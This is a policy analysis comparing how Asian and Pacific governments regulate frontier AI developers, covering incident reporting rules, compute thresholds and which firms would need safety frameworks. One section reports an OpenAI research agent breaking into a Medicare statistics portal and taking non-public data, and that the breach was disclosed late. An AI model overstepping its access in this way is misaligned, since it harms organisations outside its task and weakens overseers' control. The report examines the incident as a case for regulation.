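The safety duty in South Korea's AI Basic Act applies only to a system that meets three conditions: its training used at least 10^26 FLOPs in total, it uses the most advanced technology, and it risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026), which reports the ministry's explanation, confirms that all three are required.

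Korea's computing threshold matches the usual American one, but none of its conditions concerns revenue. The third condition is much vaguer than California's definition of catastrophic risk, which specifies numbers for deaths and damage. It is also broader, because Korea's constitution protects privacy, equality and property as fundamental rights. A model that exposed millions of private messages might meet this condition without injuring anyone.

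The third condition is also somewhat circular. Acme would have to assess its model's danger to find out whether the law required it to do so. A company that concluded its model was safe could argue that it had no obligations to the ministry.

Officials said in January 2026 that effectively no model in Korea or abroad had reached the standard, according to the broadcaster SBS's report on their briefing, *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*. If they meant computation alone, the statement was doubtful even then, because the research group Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 used well over 10^26 FLOPs. They may have meant that no model met all three conditions, since SBS adds that they also consider a model's design goals and level of risk. The ministry does not seem to have published a later count, and the January statement is a poor guide to the rest of the year.

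### What a covered developer has to do

Article 32 requires the developer to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results of both to the minister. The ministry issued guidelines on the day the act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI* describes them as covering who is responsible, how to monitor a system, when to escalate an incident inside the company, and how to submit the results. The guidelines are a non-binding reference document.

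Korea requires Acme to manage risks and report on them whether or not it has promised anything, while California requires Acme to write its own commitments in a safety framework and keep them. If Acme set its threshold at nineteen captured networks out of twenty, keeping to that threshold would not by itself satisfy Article 32, which requires Acme to mitigate the risk. In principle, the ministry therefore has a better basis than California's attorney general for objecting to a weak safeguard.

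*불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026) compares the Korean approach with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for outside checks each time AI reaches a certain level of ability. The resemblance is fairly loose, because Korea's numerical threshold is based on the computation that went into a model rather than on the model's abilities, and the published accounts of Article 32 mention no outside evaluator.

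### The draft notice on incidents

Korean AI rules come in four layers. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the act is the foundation, the decree puts the act's duties into operation, ministerial notices specify how to comply, and guidelines supply checklists and forms. In the summer of 2026, the ministry was consulting on a notice for Article 32. Unlike the January guidelines, the notice would bind developers.

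The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade body whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, responded on August 24. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) sets out the reports that the draft would require:

- a first report within 24 hours of learning about a safety incident
- a report on the initial response within seven days of the first report
- a final report within 15 days of the first report, giving the cause, the scale of the damage, the follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a repeat

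If Acme learned of an incident at noon on March 1 and reported it at noon on March 2, it would have until March 9 to describe its response and until March 17 to explain the cause. The usual deadline for a first report is 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois.

The draft defines an incident as a case where a failure of the AI, or something similar, causes a risk to materialize or seriously harms public safety. The theft of model weights that nobody had yet misused would probably fall outside this definition, as it does in California.

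BSA objects that the definition is too vague. Because fundamental rights cover so much, companies might report ordinary wrong answers, and officials would have to search through them for the dangerous cases. BSA asks for a definition based on death, serious injury or substantial property damage. The criticism of the drafting is fair, but BSA's version would leave out serious invasions of privacy that the act seems intended to cover. Its complaint about the 24-hour deadline is weaker, because a first report can be short and the draft gives companies more time to investigate the cause.

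Another objection concerns companies that modify someone else's model. The draft counts all training-related computation, including fine-tuning, except computation that did not substantially improve performance. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOPs, just under the threshold, and a customer adds 6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. The whole duty would fall on the customer, including assessing original training that it never saw, and the original developer would have no duty. BSA sensibly proposes limiting the customer's duty to the risks its own changes create. The problem should be rare, though, because fine-tuning normally takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train a large model.

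BSA mainly asked the ministry to delay the notice. In March the ministry had set up a group of experts to review the act. BSA, which takes part in the group, expected it to reconsider the computing threshold, whether the duties apply to models or to finished systems, and who bears them. If these changed, companies that had built their procedures around the notice might have to rebuild them. But waiting for the review would leave developers with only the non-binding guidelines on how to carry out a duty that was already law.

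### Foreign companies, fines and the grace period

Foreign AI companies operating in Korea must name a representative in the country to deal with the government, as CSET notes. The representative of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic would presumably handle its safety filing.

The fines are very small relative to the size of the companies. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives a maximum of 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. California's maximum is $1 million. The Korean fine applies to failing to notify users about AI, failing to name a representative, or disobeying a minister's order to stop or correct a violation. Poor risk assessment is not on that list, so it seems the minister could fine Acme for it only if the company disobeyed an order to correct its work.

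Even these fines are mostly on hold, because the ministry announced a grace period of at least one year, until January 22, 2027, at the earliest. During that time, officials will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases. ZDNet Korea gives deaths and serious human rights violations as examples, and Digital Today also lists damage to the nation.

Civil society groups had already called the regulation "virtually non-existent" when the ministry published its draft decree in November 2025, while industry voices said it would harm competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. For frontier developers, the civil society groups were closer to the truth. The duty is unlikely to have been a heavy burden in 2026, because officials say it covers no existing model and they have mostly suspended its small fines. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry official in charge of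 AI policy, told reporters that the act was not perfect and that the government would work on amendments while enforcing it.

### Filing without publishing

When a rule has developers file their safety work with the government rather than publish it, researchers and journalists can't check it, and rival companies can't copy better methods. If a Korean official overlooks a threshold as weak as Acme's threshold of nineteen networks, probably nobody else outside the company will notice it.

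However, a company can tell the ministry things it would never publish on its website. Acme, for example, could tell the ministry exactly how its model broke into five networks without helping anyone repeat the attack. The Korean filing also includes results, while a framework is mostly plans.

The value of that information depends on whether the ministry can use it. Its 2027 budget plan allots more than 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won, around $20 million, to AI safety and trust, according to figures that a member of the National Assembly obtained. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports a 224-fold gap. That ratio exaggerates the neglect, since data centers need expensive hardware and a few good evaluators could review a handful of filings. But the safety budget has to cover much more than Article 32.

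Koreans can still read the frameworks that American developers publish for California. The loss matters more for a Korean developer that does no business in California, because Korea would not require it to publish one. Governments can also require both methods, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### Amendments in 2026

The amendments to the Korean act have so far concerned other matters. One became law on January 20, two days before the act took effect, and its remaining parts took effect on July 21. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes changes to the national AI strategy committee, public procurement and support for people who have difficulty using AI. The cabinet approved another amendment on October 13. It covers sharing training data from government projects and takes effect in April 2027, according to 이's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*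 (2026).

Some pending bills would affect frontier developers. 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that members introduced nine bills to amend the act between June 22 and August 3. Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party proposed letting the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This could avoid the circular condition in Article 32, because the government would decide which models were dangerous. Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party proposed requiring companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. As 안 describes them, neither proposal would require developers to publish a safety framework.

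The government has shown little interest in a separate frontier law. In September, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said Korea had no room to slow down, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). His ministry was then revising its guidelines on high-impact AI. On November 6, the national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should normally amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. 오마이뉴스's *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* reports that members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI by October 19. The committee classed only 15 of them as bills on safety and trust. It also created a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan. Any stronger frontier duty will therefore probably come through Article 32 or the notice issued under it.

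### Vietnam and India

Vietnam's general AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025 and which took effect in March 2026, does not require developers to write and follow a catastrophic-risk framework. It divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk and places the heaviest duties on the high-risk group. These categories work reasonably well for a system that screens patients or job applicants, because its use shows whom it could hurt, but badly for a general-purpose model with no single use. The developer of such a model might owe high-risk duties once someone builds it into a high-risk system, but the model alone probably would not trigger them. Unlike Korea's law, Vietnam's is not based on a computing threshold.

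The AI governance guidelines that India's government released in November 2025 favor existing laws and voluntary measures over a new AI statute, so a developer would not break any law just by ignoring the guidelines' advice on managing risk.

### China's binding filings and voluntary frameworks

China's rules have more force than Korea's but address a different problem. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes general chatbots. Regulators can keep a service off the market until they are satisfied.

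The assessment deals mostly with content. Technical requirements from 2024 list 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination and infringement of intellectual property, and providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. A model could answer all of these acceptably and still be able to break into a company's network. The measures also exclude models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not cover the dangers of using a powerful model internally. Officials publish lists of services that have completed the filing, but not the assessments.

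Chinese work on catastrophic risk is voluntary. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in 2024 and revised in September 2025, is guidance that discusses loss of control and AI help with weapons of mass destruction. The closest match to a Western company's safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI released in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give earlier warnings. Zhipu.ai had earlier signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework.

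China's government had not released a draft of a comprehensive AI law by the end of 2025, so no official bill would have required developers to write a safety framework. Chinese scholars have published drafts, but these have no legal force. Chinese regulators could plausibly add tests for dangerous capabilities to the existing security assessment without a new statute. Developers would then have to pass the state's tests, but might never have to say publicly what they would do if a model failed them.

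## Why did Japan, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia choose voluntary or promotional measures?

By early December 2026, none of these four countries had a law in force that required AI developers to publish or follow a safety framework. Japan and Taiwan had passed promotional AI laws, which set goals, create official bodies and support the industry but place no enforceable safety duty on developers. Singapore relied on guidance, and Australia had abandoned a plan for mandatory rules in 2025. The four governments mostly said they wanted more AI built and used, and that existing laws could deal with much of the harm. In November 2026, however, Australia and Japan both set out plans for binding duties.

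| Country | Main instrument | What it asks of a frontier developer | If the developer ignores it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Cooperate with government measures | Officials can investigate, advise and name the company | Outline of a bill with binding duties |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Nothing specific to frontier models | The act sets no penalty | Ministries writing rules for high-risk uses |
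| Singapore | Model governance frameworks and testing tools | Follow guidance voluntarily | Nothing, unless it breaks another law | Stronger safeguards under study |
| Australia | National AI Plan, December 2025 | Obey existing law and follow guidance | Nothing, unless it breaks another law | Six mandatory duties announced, no act passed |

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025 with support from the governing coalition and most large opposition parties, according to CoinGeek's *Japan’s new AI laws promote R&D, safeguarding the public* (2025). The act set up a strategic headquarters of the prime minister and the whole cabinet to write a basic plan for AI. Businesses that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures. After a serious incident, officials can investigate a company, advise it and publish what they find. They can also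 name companies they consider malicious.

The act contains no fines. If Acme's model broke into five Japanese networks and officials asked for its test results, Acme could refuse. The government could publicize the refusal, which might worry a company with many Japanese customers but would matter little to one with few. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) reports that the government acknowledged in a document that some providers did not cooperate with investigations.

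The government gave its reasons in the first Basic Plan made under the act. The Japan News' *Japanese Govt Plans to Double Staff Tasked with Checking AI Safety* (2025) describes a December 2025 draft, in which the government warned that Japan was falling behind in AI development and investment, with the gap becoming more conspicuous every year. The government wanted Japan to offer the world's best environment for developing and using AI. It planned to loosen privacy law so companies could train models more easily, and to double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, then about 30 people, to help calm public worries about crime and disinformation.

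The cabinet revised the plan on July 14, 2026, months after adopting it. Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* links the early revision to rapid advances in AI, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The new version called for stronger cyber defenses and a much more capable safety institute. Developers' duties stayed the same because a cabinet plan cannot bind companies.

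### Taiwan leaves risk to its ministries

Taiwan's AI Basic Act, which passed on December 23, 2025, and took effect on January 14, 2026, has no penalties. Mok and Chu (2026), in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*, see this as a way to keep compliance costs low and leave room for stricter rules later. The act has only 20 clauses and rests on seven principles: sustainability, human autonomy, privacy, security, transparency, fairness and accountability. Mok and Chu also point out that Clause 11 favors new technology where existing laws conflict with the act's approach. Clause 17 exempts developers from compensating people for high-risk applications still in research and development.

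The act delegates risk classification to the government. In July 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs published a framework with three broad groups of risk, according to the Central News Agency's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架* (2026). The groups are flaws in a system's technical design, problems that arise after deployment or during use, and wider damage to society and the environment. Each ministry lists the AI uses in its own field and checks them against the framework's 20 subcategories.

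A ministry treats a use of AI as high-risk if it finds that the use could cause severe harm. United Daily News' *「AI 風險分類」線上檢核系統 數發部攜手八大部會年底完成* (2026) reports three minimum requirements for such uses: disclosure that AI is involved, rules on remedies and compensation, and an insurance scheme. Ministries have until January 2028 to write or amend the necessary rules.

Hou Yi-hsiu, the deputy digital minister, said AI uses vary too much between ministries for a single risk scale to determine everyone's rights and duties. The first eight bodies to do the assessment cover health, justice, the economy, education, finance, transport, communications and labor. However, no single ministry would clearly be responsible for Acme's model, which could attack a hospital, a bank or a railway.

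Premier Cho Jung-tai presented the program as a balance between innovation, social welfare and human rights, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). *Taiwan eases investment rules for AI center infrastructure projects* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the government cannot afford to build all the computing centers the country needs, so since April 2026 it has offered tax incentives to companies that build and run them.

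### Singapore's guidance and sector rules

Singapore has no general AI statute. Since the early 2020s, it has published model governance frameworks that organizations can choose to adopt. The January 2026 edition, described in The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*, advises organizations to limit an AI agent's risks before deploying it, keep humans accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. The government also offers a testing toolkit called AI Verify.

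Regulators add guidance or requirements for particular sectors. According to Computer Weekly's *Singapore unveils efforts to govern agentic AI, prepare for post-quantum era* (2025), medical diagnosis must meet higher standards of validation than logistics. The Monetary Authority of Singapore released AI risk guidelines in October 2026. A company that ignores the model frameworks breaks no AI law, but consumer protection law still applies.

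Most of this guidance concerns organizations that use AI. A bank in Singapore that deployed Acme's model would have to consider which accounts and systems the model could reach, but Acme would not have to tell the government how it had tested the model or what it would do if a test went badly.

Singapore asks frontier developers for information and access to their models but does not require either. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, explained in a written reply to Parliament on October 6, 2026, that access alone may not give a complete picture of the risks. She added that a rigid requirement "could even be counter-productive" if companies responded by sharing less, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*.

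Access to a model reveals only part of its risk, which is a reason to ask for more information, such as test results and incident reports, rather than to make access voluntary. The concern about cooperation is more serious for a small country that companies could disappoint without losing much. But on the same day, at a hearing in Sydney, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, so a requirement at least to report incidents seems unlikely to end cooperation.

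Another minister, Tan Kiat How, argued that criminals can also download open-weight models and adapt them for attacks. The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies* quotes him as saying "the onus is on Singapore and our organisations" to protect themselves. Better defenses would help against any attacker, but Tan's argument does not cover a frontier developer losing control of its own agent, as had happened in Australia.

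### Australia drops its mandatory guardrails

In September 2024, Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* notes that his paper offered three ways to make them law. The proposal treated advanced general-purpose models as high-risk, so developers would have had duties before anyone used a model for a particular purpose.

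A Senate committee supported this approach after an eight-month inquiry. It wanted an AI law that defined general-purpose models as high-risk and held their developers to stricter testing and transparency standards, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. Unions also supported mandatory rules, mainly because employers were using AI to monitor and dismiss workers.

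Business groups resisted proposals to regulate AI at work. IDM's *AI in the Workplace* reports that the Business Council of Australia accepted the need for "sensible guardrails" but warned that duplicative rules would deter investment. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry predicted heavy burdens on employers. These objections have some force against rules for every company that buys hiring software, but little against rules for a few frontier developers. Husic's proposal covered both kinds of company, which gave a much larger part of the economy a reason to oppose it.

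In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had identified the gaps in existing law. A report published the same month, drawing on 64 experts in AI and public policy, claimed to have found those gaps. Greg Sadler, the report's lead author, accepts in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that the medical regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft, but he says nobody was responsible for the wider dangers of general-purpose models. The vast majority of the experts judged current law inadequate for all five threats they considered. The survey result comes from the report's own press release, and experts who join such a project may be more worried than most, but Sadler's point about responsibility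 does not depend on the survey.

The Australian government sided with the skeptics. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 built on existing law and left each regulator responsible for harms in its own field. Ministers said in the plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe* that this would give business certainty and let the state respond quickly to new dangers. They offered companies voluntary guidance on six practices and promised an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. They also said they would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

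The same chapter cites a Treasury review, which found that people have the same consumer protections for AI products as for other goods. Those protections are useful to someone who buys a faulty AI product, but less useful when a developer's agent attacks an organization that was never the developer's customer.

### An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages later released by a minister to reconstruct what happened next. On June 19, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance program Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, but OpenAI did not tell the agency until September 10, when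 it emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The prime minister's office found out nine days after that email.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologized for the unauthorized access and for its response. The practical damage seems to have been small, but the breach showed how much Australia depended on a foreign company to report its own mistake.

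If Australia had already required developers to report such incidents within 72 hours, and that period had started on August 12, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by August 15, and the government would have learned of it almost four weeks earlier. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened the delay between June 19 and the discovery. OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents better to discover the breach sooner.

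Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI on August 20, three weeks before OpenAI's email. At the committee's October 6 hearing, the Labor chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This is a strong argument for a reporting duty, because a victim cannot report a breach it has not noticed.

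OpenAI's Kwon said that society's representatives should make more of these decisions, and Anthropic was also open to a reporting law. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* notes that both companies had agreed to buy computing power from large Australian data centers that were still awaiting clearance. This gave them good reason to sound cooperative, so they may not support every detail of a bill.

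The committee sent early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on October 12. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

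### What the government proposed in November

On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate rapid review, whose findings it did not release. The review only asked officials to "consider" mandatory incident reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Ministers went further in their own announcement and proposed duties for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which summarizes the *Guardian*'s report, lists six:

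- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- report incidents to the government quickly
- allow independent evaluation of models
- publish safety frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules

The fifth duty would bring Australia close to the American state laws. Australia would also require companies to manage serious risks regardless of what they committed to in their frameworks, as South Korea does. The list does not separately require a company to follow its own framework, so the bill will need to specify whether violating it is an offense.

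iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that a new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". The government is also considering a criminal offense for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. In late November, the parliamentary committee published its final report with 46 recommendations, one of which would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to a company's systems. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), published on December 2, stresses that the recommendations do not change current law.

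Australia had started to change course before the Medicare breach. On July 15, eight weeks before OpenAI's email, Albanese announced mandatory Australian AI Standards focused on large data centers and AI training, with requirements on energy, water and safety. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* concluded at the time that the government now accepted the need for purpose-built AI regulation. In September, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The breach probably did not start the move to binding rules, but it gave frontier safety a much larger place in them.

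That history could also delay Australia's planned law, which would cover data centers and creators' rights as well as dangerous models. In Britain, ministers tied AI safety to copyright and then failed to introduce a bill. Australian ministers had aimed to introduce their bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. After the November announcement, EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date.

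### Japan drafts penalties and Singapore waits

Japan followed on November 27, when a government panel outlined a bill to amend the AI Promotion Act. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* links the change to rising AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Infobae, which drew on several other outlets, voluntary cooperation would remain the general rule. But providers of powerful services that could cause widespread harm would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and notify the government when they detected serious harm or a concrete risk of it.

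The government would first recommend a correction, then issue an order if Acme ignored the recommendation without a valid reason. Acme could be punished only for disobeying that order or a demand for information. The newspaper Nikkei reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $627,000), though the official outline does not include a figure. The government plans a public consultation and hopes to submit the bill in 2027. The reported duties do not include publishing a safety framework.

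Singapore's position has changed less. Teo said the government was studying more rigorous testing, independently verifiable evidence of safety and stronger oversight for high-risk uses. In September, Singapore had joined the European Union and 19 other countries in calling for stronger safeguards on frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*. But it did not require developers at home to adopt them. Taiwan has kept to its timetable, and Hou said in September that countries would need to set standards for autonomous agents together.

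### Which explanations fit the four cases?

None of the four has a frontier developer comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic. This may have made the problem seem less urgent, but it could equally make regulation easier, since most of the cost would fall on foreign companies. South Korea shows that a country can legislate without a large frontier industry; its officials said that no model yet met the criteria for its safety duty to apply.

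The wish to attract investment is a better-supported explanation. It appears in Japan's Basic Plan, Taiwan's tax incentives and Australian ministers' speeches. Singapore focuses more on adoption. From 2027, businesses there can claim tax deductions worth 400 percent of qualifying AI spending, up to an annual cap, according to Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026). But Australia, which still wants investment, now argues that safety duties will help attract it by building trust. Albanese also said that AI's need for land and energy lets Australia set the terms. South Korea, too, put its safety duty in a law that is mostly about industrial growth. The desire for investment seems to explain how lenient the rules are, including Korea's small fines and Japan's warnings before punishment, better than it explains whether a country has binding rules.

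Australia and Singapore both expressed confidence in existing law, but the Medicare breach badly weakened Australia's case for relying on it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. No court has tested that claim, and police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Still, ministers are considering a new offense, which suggests they don't think the existing ones are enough.

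Little direct evidence shows that trade relations with the United States determined these choices. Australia may have wanted partly to avoid a dispute, since its National AI Plan mentions a planned technology deal with Washington and the aim of reducing regulatory friction. But in late 2026 Australia passed its Digital Duty of Care Act, which makes online services, including AI chatbots, meet minimum safety standards. WSOC-TV's *Australia passes online safety law* reports that companies could face penalties of up to 5 percent of global revenue and that the US ambassador objected to the burden on American firms. South Korea's safety duty took effect even though the country also depends heavily on American trade and military protection.

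The four governments rely partly on rules made elsewhere. Taiwan wants its risk categories to match international standards, and Japan's outline cites the incident-reporting deadlines in California, New York and Illinois. Officials in Taipei and Singapore can read the frameworks that companies publish for California, but these give a government no information about a particular incident. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident in California because it killed or injured nobody. Even if it had, OpenAI would have reported it to California's emergency office and had no duty to tell Australia.

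Experience with the companies may explain the recent changes better than any of these general motives. Australia learned of a breach months late, and Japan found that some providers would not answer its questions. Singapore had received no reports of unsupervised agents attacking its government agencies, and it still preferred to rely on good relations with the labs.

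## Which developers would have to publish a framework?

Australia's planned duties would apply to frontier AI companies, a term that its bill will have to define. American laws and bills define such companies by up to three measures: the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue, and its spending on AI. The choice of measures affects who is covered. In Illinois, for example, a laboratory could spend billions of dollars on a model as powerful as any on the market and not have to publish a framework because it hadn't started selling anything.

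### What each test measures

Training computation is a proxy for ability, since models that took more computation to train have generally been more capable. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, so it can know whether the law applies before there is a model to test. A rule based directly on dangerous abilities would be circular in the same way as South Korea's, because a company would have to test for those abilities to find out whether the rule applied. But computation is an imperfect proxy, because two models with the same total can differ greatly in what they can do.

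Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance and, loosely, for how many people use its products. The Illinois act counts all gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year, whatever the source, so an online retailer that trained a frontier model could meet the revenue threshold because of its grocery sales.

Spending is used as a proxy for how seriously a company is trying to build advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill from Obernolte and Trahan, counts spending on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. It doesn't list the cost of running finished models for customers, so a company would have to separate that cost from the rest. Michigan's HB 4668 counts only computing costs.

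| Measure | Training test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and California laws, and Utah's failed bill | Over 10^26 operations | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Over $5 million in computing for the model | Over $100 million in computing across models in twelve months |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over 36 months |
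| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both over 36 months |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, with two further conditions | None |
| EU AI Act, heaviest duties | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by regulators | None |

A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act would also have to hire verifiers licensed by the government. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that this tier contains roughly five companies. Hendrix names five that a test of $500 million in annual revenue would cover: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The choice between these tests therefore makes little difference to whether the best-known companies need a framework, but it matters for lesser-known ones.

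Michigan's figures are in dollars, so comparing them with the others requires converting them to operations. If, to use round numbers, a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. Michigan's $5 million would buy only 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about a twenty-eighth of the usual threshold. Michigan's $100 million test is therefore mainly what keeps small companies out.

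As computing gets cheaper, developers can also use more of it to train a model before reaching a threshold set in dollars. If the price per operation halved, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26 operations instead of 7 × 10^25.

### Four invented developers

Acme, the invented developer from earlier sections, is the large incumbent in this example. Birch, Cedar and Delta are three other invented companies. All four offer their models in the United States and Europe, and their computing costs are based on the prices above.

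- Acme earns $20 billion a year and has spent $40 billion on AI over three years. Its largest model took 10^27 operations.
- Birch has earned $30 million a year for three years and spent $1.5 billion on AI in that time. It trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations last year, at a computing cost of about $167 million.
- Cedar earns $1 million a year. Investors have given it enough to spend $4 billion over three years, $2 billion of it last year, when it trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for about $417 million.
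- Delta earns $800 million a year from a popular AI app and has spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years. Its best model took only 2 × 10^25 operations and about $28 million in computing. All its training runs last year cost $60 million together.

| Developer | Illinois and California | Michigan bill | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act's heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | Framework | Framework | Framework, with the higher tier's duties | Apply |
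| Birch | Reports but no framework | Framework | Framework | Apply |
| Cedar | Reports but no framework | Framework | Reports but no framework | Apply |
| Delta | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Apply |

Birch exceeds the federal bill's $50 million revenue threshold because the bill adds up three years of revenue. Birch earns $30 million a year, which comes to $90 million. Anyone who read the threshold as annual would wrongly conclude that Birch was exempt.

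Conversely, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that trained a frontier model but spent only $800 million on AI over three years would have to publish a framework in Illinois but not under the federal FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has proposed a different combination. The proposal it published in June would cover a company with very large models if its yearly AI revenue tops $500 million or its yearly AI research budget tops $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Cedar would qualify through its spending. Birch would not if it spread its $1.5 billion evenly, because it would have spent only $500 million in any year. The FRONTIER Act would do the reverse, requiring a framework from Birch but not Cedar. Anthropic's result is easier to defend, because Cedar spends more and has trained the larger model.

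### Laboratories with money but no customers

Cedar is the hardest case for a revenue test because its low revenue doesn't make its work less dangerous. It has spent more than Birch, trained a larger model, and may be using that model every day inside the company.

The June draft of the federal bill relied on revenue alone. *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue could train frontier models without having any obligations, and it credits the July bill with fixing this, but the fix is only partial. Under the July text, every developer above 10^26 operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports, whatever its revenue. But only large developers would need a framework, and a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. Cedar would therefore still not need a framework, though it would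 if the bill required meeting only one of the two tests.

Transparency reports would not substitute well for a framework. The congressional text would require them to list the risk assessments that a developer carried out under its framework. Cedar would have no framework, so it could apparently list none and still comply. In Illinois, a developer below the revenue threshold doesn't have to summarize any risk assessments.

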